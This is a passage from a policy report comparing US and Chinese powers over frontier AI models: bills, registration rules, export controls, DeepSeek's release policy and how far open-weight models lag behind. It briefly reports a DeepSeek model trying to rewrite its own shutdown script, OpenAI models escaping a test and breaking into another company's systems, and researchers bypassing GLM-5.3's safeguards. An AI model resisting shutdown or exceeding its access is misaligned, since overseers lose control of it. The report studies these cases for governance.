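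The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court, and disobeying an order could cost it $10 million a day.

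This would let officials stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which the Fable letter did not do. But it would also reduce the government's powers, because the procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that exposed a few minor flaws would probably not meet the standard. The Commerce Department might still call its next letter an ordinary export control, and a court would then have to decide whether the department was evading the new law.

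Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow a model down, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down. Companies would have to maintain the technical means to do so, and ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost them up to $20 million a day. The bill generally covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. A company that had published a model's weights could shut down only its own copies, so a strict reading of the requirement to maintain shutdown capability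 might discourage large firms from publishing weights.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill. Their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Under the draft, the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge that in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The senators had not settled how much power to give the government or who should run the tests. The talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks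 stall out in Senate*, 2026).

The November elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress from January 2027. Bills the old Congress has not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Thune and Cruz will also lose the positions that let them control the Senate's agenda. The new members are more willing to regulate, but Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects this to favour a light-touch law. That seems likely unless another serious incident changes Republican minds. A light federal law could leave developers freer than they are now if it overrode state duties and put little in their place.

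### How much of the weakness is a choice

The US government has little control over hosted models mostly because it has chosen not to take more. The few companies involved are in the United States and obey legal orders, as Anthropic did even while disputing one. Congress could require testing, and presidents have some power to act without it. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their training and safety tests to the government. Lawyers disputed whether the act gave him that authority, but Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before a court had ruled on the question.

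Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that Trump remained opposed to regulation. He expressed the same view in his remarks on guardrails and self-policing later that month.

His administration gives two main reasons. The first is that burdensome rules would slow American companies and endanger the country's lead, as Trump argued at the start of Executive Order 14409. If the lead over China is small, even short delays could matter. But an agreement that imposed the same tests on Chinese developers would remove much of this objection, if Washington believed Beijing was enforcing it. Companies have also faced disruption without legislation. Fable's 18 days offline probably harmed Anthropic more than a scheduled review would have, and the company wants a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a fair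 and transparent process.

The other reason is Sacks's fear of "regulatory capture", in which the biggest companies shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out. Any licensing system carries this risk, because a large company can afford lawyers and auditors that a new one cannot. The FRONTIER Act is meant to reduce this risk by placing its heaviest duties on the biggest spenders. The administration's own framework looks more open to capture, because three of the largest developers commented on the draft while many smaller ones still do not know what it contains.

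Some of the government's weakness comes from a lack of legal authority and expertise. No statute was written to let a president block a purely domestic model release, and the courts might reject an improvised legal basis for doing so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory testing by the Commerce Department's AI center, under which a developer could release its model if the center missed a deadline. The requirement would then be only as strong as the center's staff and tools, and the center would struggle in its present weakened state. The NSA has more people who understand hacking, but testing for biological dangers or for deception takes other specialists. The institute counts only about five frontier labs, however, so the government would not need an enormous agency.

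Both shortages began as government choices, but reversing those choices would not end them immediately. Trump could publish the framework and extend it to open-weight models by signing an order. If he asked Congress for a law, he could perhaps have one within months, but officials would then need more time to write rules and hire testers.

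## What the Chinese government can require of AI developers

Chinese law already requires companies to satisfy officials before they offer an AI model to the public, while Congress spent much of 2026 arguing about a similar requirement. But the Chinese officials mainly check whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable, and the law covers only services for people in China. A company that publishes a model's weights, or uses a powerful model only internally, can largely avoid the law. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed wider controls on exports of AI technology, though companies would get permission to publish weights almost automatically.

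### Registration and security assessment

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. The measures apply to companies that use AI to generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, as nearly any general chatbot could, its provider must assess its security and register it with the CAC.

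The company first tests the model itself, then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its blocked keywords, test questions and a description of its training data. Provincial officials study the file and try out the model, then pass the case to Beijing for a final decision. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model goes through a shorter provincial procedure. Officially this is a filing and not a license, but the difference is small in practice because a company that skips it risks an order to suspend its service. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

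China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The committee listed 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Testers put 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions in a second set, which it should refuse, and no more than 5% in a third set, which it should answer. Without the 5% limit, a developer could pass by making its model refuse every question about China.

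The 31 risks do not include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The committee advised developers to watch for such long-term dangers but set no pass mark for them. The 90% threshold is tolerable for embarrassing answers, but a model that gave useful help with one in ten requests about making a pathogen would be extremely dangerous.

Other Chinese texts cover these dangers but put no firm duties on developers. The standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, listed in the law firm HSF Kramer's tracker of Chinese AI rules, discusses loss of control but is only guidance. In October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the article directs the government to support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. These are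 tasks for the state, so a company cannot violate them.

The registration system still gives the government firm control over hosted services. The CAC knows who runs them, can demand information about their training data and algorithms, and can order them offline. In late 2025, its Shanghai office ran special enforcement actions aimed at generative AI companies, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). The CAC could probably add tests for hacking or weapons knowledge by revising the standard, without a new law. The US government has no procedure that it could extend in the same way.

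### Models for download and models for internal use

The 2023 measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a model, however powerful, and let its staff use it for months without registering it. The measures would not have covered a Chinese equivalent of the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into another company's systems in July.

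Open-weight releases are harder to classify. Uploading model weights to an American website such as Hugging Face is not obviously a service to the Chinese public, and the measures contain no procedure for it. Most developers also run a hosted version in China, which they must register. Anyone who downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot on them must register it too. But a person who removes a model's safeguards and runs it privately is not offering a service to anyone.

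Since December 2023, an ethics rule has required companies and other organizations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee. Outside experts must also review a few kinds of project, including highly autonomous decision systems for situations that could endanger people. However, each organization appoints its own committee, and the rule doesn't limit a model's capabilities.

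| Rule | Hosted service in China | Weights for download | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Assessment and registration | No procedure for the upload | Exempt |
| Ethics review measures, 2023 | Review of sensitive research | Review of sensitive research | Review of sensitive research |
| Export registration, October 2026 | Not covered | Registration, if the technology is on the list | Not covered unless the technology goes abroad |
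| Proposed export catalogue | Not covered | Automatic license | Not covered unless the technology goes abroad |

### Proposals for tiers

By the spring of 2026 several Chinese legal scholars wanted to regulate open-weight models according to how dangerous they were. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a roundtable held in May by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would face substantive export controls and a security assessment. Developers would generally not open-source technology that touched on national security. Huang Li wanted the government to keep a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone synthesize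 the components of a biological or chemical weapon.

The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) meanwhile called in Alibaba, ByteDance (TikTok's parent company) and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report of 7 July that Cheung and Wang cite. Officials at the meetings also suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. They seem to have been at least as worried about losing valuable technology to foreigners as about what a model might do. The summary in the OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026) lists preventing Western acquisition as one purpose of the limits.

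In August, Cheung and Wang thought that Beijing was moving towards tiers, but that the idea was still being discussed mostly by scholars and in Party media. The October proposal adopted part of the idea. The proposal would put the most capable models under export control, as Chen had suggested, but exempt their open-source release from the difficult part of that control.

### What the October announcement would control

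On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (MOFCOM, 2026). Of these, 23 are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a license to export restricted ones.

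The ministries put the technical thresholds in an annex. Rong Zhihui (2026), in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, reports that a large model's core technology would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.
- Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

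The FRONTIER Act in Congress uses the same figure of 10^26 operations. Parameters are easy to count once a model is public, but usually only the developer knows how much computing it used. A model's place in the top ten depends on which ranking is used. According to Rong, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

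Two other tests depend on the training data and apply to models of any size. Companies could not export a model that they trained on what China classifies as "core data" and then used to provide a service. They would need a license if the training data was only "important".

The thresholds for agents are more complex. One would restrict technology that lets at least 60 agents work together and meets standards for speed and agreement. Another covers agents that can choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy. An agent that met such standards and was built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work would move to the prohibited list. The proposal also covers some chip designs and technology for linking very large clusters of AI chips.

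The part closest to Bletchley's concerns covers hacking. The ministries would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. A MOFCOM spokesperson said one reason was the danger of "non-state actors" obtaining such tools. Bessent used the same term in May for the people his proposed protocol was meant to stop. China has thus proposed a domestic rule with a similar aim, although the two governments have announced no protocol.

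MOFCOM's rules apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers would therefore count as an export, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported, but letting that customer use it over the internet would not. The rules would therefore not stop a foreign criminal from opening an account with a Chinese AI service. Washington took almost the opposite approach to Fable, on weaker legal grounds.

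### How it treats open-source releases

The announcement exempts technology already in the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. For future releases, the spokesperson promised automatic licenses that would let companies export essentially as soon as they applied. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) ("China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power") reported that models above 2 trillion parameters are exempt if already open-sourced, and that new ones can get automatic licenses.

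Closed models would therefore face stricter treatment than open ones. Baidu would generally need an ordinary license to install ERNIE 5.0 on a foreign company's servers, but it could get an automatic one to publish the weights for anyone, including that company. This makes little sense as a way to keep dangerous models from criminals, but more as industrial policy, because Beijing wants Chinese models to be widely used but does not want a foreign company to buy exclusive control of the underlying technology.

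The proposal uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the fictional ban on publishing weights in "Decentralised mayhem", but its rule is nearly the opposite, since it would license open weights automatically. They would still need a license, however, so if MOFCOM changed its mind about open weights, it could require an ordinary license for them by changing one line of its policy.

### What is already in force

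Most of this is still a proposal. Public comment closed on 15 November, and the prohibitions, thresholds and licenses will apply only once the ministries adopt a revised catalogue.

The registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the new catalogue is in force, a company must register on a MOFCOM website before it exports any of the listed technologies. This applies if it transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add other cases. Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October must also be registered. The company reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price.

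These questions suit a trade deal better than an open-weight release, which has no single recipient or country and often no price. The announcement does not list safety test results among the main reporting requirements. MOFCOM also leaves companies to judge whether their technology is on the list, so it may not learn of a model if the developer believes, or pretends to believe, that the model falls just below a threshold.

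DeepSeek, China's best-known developer of open-weight models, and MiniMax, a developer in Shanghai, were the first companies publicly reported to have registered. On 22 October the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian announced that both had gone through the procedure without difficulty and then completed their open-sourcing and overseas licensing. The account was responding to rumours that China was about to block AI exports, so it had a reason to describe the process as painless. But the whole procedure took less than a week, which supports that description.

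Foreigners had been using DeepSeek's models long before registration, as ChinaTechNews.com noted in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), so registration changed little for users. But it established that a leading developer would report to a ministry before licensing a model abroad, which gives Beijing some warning. In a week, officials could stop a release they already feared, but they would hardly have time to discover a danger they had not suspected.

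### DeepSeek's own rules

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will decide whether a model is safe to release. The company still favors open weights, which it says help research and let outsiders examine its models. But according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it now requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for offering it for download, so it may run a model on its own website but decide that the weights are not safe enough to publish.

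The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading models that companies offer only as hosted services. The comparison determines which of three tiers the model falls into. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns a tier separately for each risk, so a model could be in the top tier for cyberattacks and the bottom one for biological risks.

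| Tier | Compared with other models | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | The usual safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis, safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the frontier | Committee approval and documented evidence that the remaining risk is well below DeepSeek's red lines |

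Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek tests each model without the filters that protect its hosted service, because the filters do not come with the weights. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing, reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the filters on and 40% with them off. A company that tested only its hosted version would badly underestimate the risk of publishing the weights.

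Comparing models with one another is sensible in one respect: if criminals can already download a model that is just as good at hacking, another one gives them little extra help. But the standard moves whenever a competitor releases something stronger. If a rival published a model that was dangerously good at biology, DeepSeek's next model, slightly weaker but still dangerous, would count as L1. If several companies adopted the same policy, the least careful one would set the standard for all. DeepSeek's red lines are supposed to prevent this, since they describe outcomes that are unacceptable whatever other companies do, but the policy applies them most strictly in the upper two tiers.

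An ethics committee inside DeepSeek decides. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy, and open-sourcing its strongest models will face stricter review"), reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. The 2023 ethics rules also require at least seven members, so DeepSeek may have given new work to a committee it needed anyway. Several members work for teams that want models released, and none represents the government.

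Liu doubts whether companies will keep promises like these when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek has not yet had to choose publicly between the two. The first test will come when its committee places a finished model in the top tier while a competitor is about to release a similar one.

### Can Beijing stop any release it wants to?

Many China specialists would say that the Chinese government can control the country's AI developers. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is sure that it can prevent Chinese companies from releasing model weights, "whether through legal or other means". Because officials let companies release DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, he infers that they did not consider the models' risks unacceptable.

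The government's record with technology companies supports him. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, Chinese regulators halted a share sale by the financial company Ant Group that would have been the largest in history. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing service Didi listed in New York, the CAC ordered app stores to remove it. Neither company publicly resisted, and an AI developer that depends on the state for permits, data centres and often investment would be unlikely to do so.

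The best recent example in AI is Manus, a startup that developed an AI agent in China, then moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Rong reports that Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, that the office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the deal in April 2026, and that Manus announced in August that it was independent again. If Beijing can make a company as rich as Meta give up a firm that had already left China, it can presumably order a developer in Hangzhou not to upload its model files.

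Beijing needed about eight months to reverse the Manus sale, but it would have to stop an open-weight release before the upload, because published weights cannot be recalled. To do that, it must know that a release is coming and that the model is dangerous, and its power over companies does not by itself give it either piece of information.

### What officials know about the models

Officials sometimes have time to find out what a model can do before its weights are published. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights 11 days later, so anyone in the government could have tested it in between. The October registration rule should also give officials notice of some releases, but that is much less useful than knowing whether a model can help a novice culture a virus.

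The Chinese government is short of expertise in testing AI models for severe risks. The CAC's reviewers are experienced at judging political content, which takes different skills from assessing biological or hacking risks. China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes is a network of existing universities and laboratories, and it has no power to approve releases. Some of the most visible testing for severe risks comes from outside the government. DeepSeek took some of its red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Concordia published the results on the shutdown script.

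Yuyuan Tantian argues that expertise is easier to get than people think. Testing a top model doesn't take the tens of thousands of chips that training one does, so research institutes and government departments could do it themselves. This is right about the hardware, but a good test for biological weapons needs biologists who know which questions matter, and a test for deception needs researchers who can tell when a model is behaving well only because it is being tested. China has such people, but assembling them into a body that can examine every important model before its release would take a year or two.

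The division of responsibility among ministries makes this harder. The CAC handles services offered to the public, MOFCOM handles exports, the science ministry oversees research ethics, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, reviews foreign investment. None is mainly responsible for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to publish. A MOFCOM official who received a worrying registration might have to ask another ministry what it meant. But the top leadership can override all of them when it cares enough, as it has with other industries, so the divisions matter most for dangers that nobody senior has noticed.

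### Why Beijing might not want to stop them

The government also has strong reasons to let companies publish their model weights. Cheung and Wang see open weights as Beijing's response to its shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. If the weights are published, developers elsewhere help improve the models, and Chinese chipmakers can examine them in full and adapt their hardware to them. Published weights also let Chinese banks, ministries and the military run AI on their own machines, without a foreign supplier that could cut them off.

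In a July speech, Xi called for both openness and measures against loss of control. Webster thinks this suggests that the leadership has not decided how to balance the two. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban on open weights, since China already monitors online life closely and the largest models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests could lead to one. A joint American and British assessment had rated the hacking abilities of recent Chinese models far behind the frontier, which may explain why China had not banned open weights by August.

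A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to do serious damage with them and the United States already has stronger models. That may well be true of a campaign against a whole country, but the argument is weaker for a criminal gang that rents a few servers for a week to attack one hospital.

Local governments have even less reason to object. Cities such as Hangzhou and Shenzhen subsidize AI companies' computing costs and compete to host them. The central government wants more than 70% of people and organizations to use AI agents and similar products by 2027, and it judges local officials partly on growth. So the provincial office that first reviews a company's registration is part of a government that wants the company to succeed. In steel and coal, local officials with similar incentives often ignored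 Beijing's environmental rules. The parallel is imperfect because Beijing must watch hundreds of steel mills but only about a dozen leading AI developers.

Companies also have influence over the central government. Before publishing the October proposal, the ministries discussed it with research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Two lawyers who joined those discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that some of the technical thresholds for AI kept changing to follow developments in the industry, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The government therefore does not seem to dictate terms to its companies, although such consultation usually produces better rules, and Washington also showed its draft framework to developers.

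### Capacity and willingness in China

On balance, Beijing can stop almost any release that it knows about and strongly opposes. It usually leaves the decision to the developer, partly because it wants the models published and partly because it cannot yet judge most of them itself. DeepSeek's policy, for example, sends even the hardest question about a model, whether it is too dangerous to publish, to a committee of the company's own employees.

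The Chinese government has ample authority to block a model's release, but it is less able than the US government to tell which releases it should block. The US has skilled hackers at the NSA and some experienced testers, though its legal authority to block a release is doubtful. An agreement with a clear and visible limit, such as a ban on publishing the weights of models above a certain size, would suit China's system well, because officials would only have to count parameters. If the agreement instead required developers to withhold any model that could help make a biological weapon, Beijing would have to rely on the developers' own tests or build a testing agency first. A limit on training or internal use would be even harder to enforce, since almost none of China's current rules cover those activities.

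Beijing could be slow to accept even a simple ban on publishing powerful weights. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, while several of China's best are open, so the ban would hurt Chinese companies much more. The government would also give up one of its main ways of making up for the chips it cannot buy. It would probably want something substantial in return, most obviously looser American chip controls.

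## Open-weight models after their release

Before Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, the Chinese government could have stopped the release with an order to one company. Afterwards, anyone with a copy could run the model, and neither the Chinese government nor Moonshot could recall those copies. The US government never had the power to stop the release, though it could still influence how American companies used the model.

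### Kimi K3

Moonshot, a startup in Beijing, launched K3 as a hosted model on 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the city government promoted it in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). It was also among the best models of any kind. Within a day it took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 in a popular ranking for one type of coding, according to The Wire China. A month later, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) listed it third in the Vals Index, another ranking of AI models, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models.

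Moonshot had a practical reason to give the weights away. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that demand for K3 exceeded the company's computing capacity, and that within days it stopped accepting new subscriptions. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot had turned away. On the day of the release, Willison (2026) found in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were offering the model on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, most of them at the same price as Moonshot.

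Moonshot's license gives it one remaining form of control over K3. A company that sells access to AI models and has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The clause looks like a way to earn money from large hosts, but Moonshot could also use these agreements to demand safety measures. Smaller hosts don't need an agreement, and criminals would ignore the license.

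It is harder to find out who modified the model. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reported that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and that the delivery company DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. Reuters did not say that either company used K3. Hugging Face, the website where Moonshot published the weights, can count downloads from its own pages, but nobody can count the copies that people make afterwards.

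### Control before and after release

Before releasing a model's weights, the developer can test the model, train it further, postpone the release or offer only a hosted version. In August Zhipu announced that it would hold back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company wanted the time to test the model and strengthen its safety controls.

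Two weeks does not seem to have been enough. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, later got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude.

Most safeguards depend on control over access to the model, and users who have the weights can often undo the rest, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The decision whether to publish the weights therefore matters more than the safeguards released with them.

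Governments still have some control after a release, starting with the download sites. Washington could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove a model. Such an order works best in the first hours, because even K3's 1.56 terabytes of files take only about three and a half hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. Chinese sites also host model weights, so Beijing would have to give a similar order at the same time. An agreement could help the two governments coordinate their orders, although anyone who already had a copy could still share it.

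Companies that host K3 are a better point of control, because the model is too big for an ordinary computer and most people will use it through a provider. The provider can monitor its customers and restore filters that the published weights lack. Each government could require providers in its territory to do both. But a customer can also install a private copy on rented servers, where the cloud company may see only that the machines are busy. Some providers will also operate in countries that have no such rules.

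Chips are scarcer than copies of a model, and most chips are where governments can find them. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Chip controls do not stop every shipment, however. In an earlier issue, Stewart (2026) reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

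A hacker also needs far less computing power than a developer. AISI ran models through long simulated attacks and estimated the cost of one run at $46 for GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. No realistic limit on chip sales would stop someone from renting that much computing power. The hardware requirement also falls over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less.

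Finally, governments can make rules for users. Hacking is already a crime in both countries, and either government could ban companies from using a particular model. Established companies would mostly obey, but they are not the users an agreement on dangerous capabilities is meant to stop. Bessent's proposed protocol on non-state actors would face the same problem.

### How far behind open-weight models are

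If closed developers restrict a dangerous capability, the restriction loses much of its value once an open-weight model has the same capability. The restriction therefore works for roughly as long as open models lag behind closed ones.

The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the closed frontier and the best American one about six, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counts the days since that closed model came out.

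The leading open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

These lags grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, while K3 had been 95 days behind at its release. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the gap between what exists and what anyone can download is larger than his figures.

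Epoch AI measured cybersecurity separately and found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones, as Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Its index combines several cybersecurity tests into one score. In October, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March, which scored 157, and GPT-5.5 from April, which scored 162. By October, the best closed model scored 171. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

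Open-weight models may not be twice as far behind in hacking as they are in general. Epoch published its figure before Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro. It also counted back from October, although Zhipu had planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Counting back from August gives a gap of about five months.

Government testers got similar results for GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found it comparable to closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, where a model must get through a whole network, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the time available to defenders seems to have shrunk. The American testing center, then called CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking, but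 six months behind overall.

Estimates of how far open models lag can depend as much on the choice of test as on the choice of model. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable. For hacking, a government might reasonably plan on a lag of four to seven months but should not count on seven.

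### What a delay would gain

Suppose the United States and China agree that only vetted users, such as security teams at hospitals and banks, may use models above a certain level of hacking ability. Closed models reach that level in January, and their providers comply. With roughly the lags Raschka found, a Chinese open-weight model would match them in April and an American one in July. Suppose Beijing then orders its developers to wait 12 months before publishing such weights.

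The Chinese model then comes out in April of the following year. But the American open-weight model still comes out the July before, and from then on anyone can download the capability. The delay therefore postpones public access by three months, from April to July, instead of twelve. Delaying the Chinese model by more than three months gains nothing more, because public access begins with the first open-weight release.

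This calculation assumes that Washington does not restrict American open-weight models, that nobody steals or leaks the weights, and that developers publish as soon as they can. It also assumes that the American developer does not need the Chinese model. If the developer planned to build on Chinese weights, as Anysphere did for Composer 2, the delay would slow it down too and gain more time.

The example now includes a developer in a third country that is not bound by the agreement and will reach the same level in October. The table shows when the first open-weight model comes out and how much later than April that is.

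| Who delays by 12 months | Only Chinese and American developers | With a third-country developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | April | April |
| China | July (3 months gained) | July (3 months gained) |
| United States | April (nothing gained) | April (nothing gained) |
| Both | April of the next year (12 months gained) | October (6 months gained) |

The third-country developer makes no difference if China acts alone, because the American model still comes out first. If both governments delay, the third-country developer halves the benefit. Extending their delay to two years would gain nothing, but persuading the third country to join would gain another six months. If the third-country developer were faster and reached the level in May, a joint delay by Washington and Beijing would gain only one month.

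Although the October date is hypothetical, some developers already work outside the United States and China. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and published its weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mistral, in France, also publishes weights. A third-country developer could start from the latest Chinese or American weights instead of training a model from scratch. A company that disliked the delay might also move abroad, as Manus did from China to Singapore.

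One reason for more optimism is that some open-weight developers may train their models on closed models' answers, a method called distillation. If only vetted users could get those answers, open-weight models might take longer to catch up, even without an order from Beijing.

Three months is also useful to defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks by itself, to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities, though Epoch scored it five points lower than Mythos Preview. Another three months would have given defenders considerably more time to fix those vulnerabilities.

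But to gain those three months, Chinese companies would have to wait a year to publish, and an American competitor would have the best open-weight model from July until the following April. China therefore has little reason to act unless Washington restricts open-weight models too, which the American review framework does not do.

### The American push against Chinese models

Washington has put more effort into discouraging Americans from using Chinese models than into limiting what open-weight models can do. Officials fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models, which are cheap and work well enough for many businesses. AsiaOne reported that the three most used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese.

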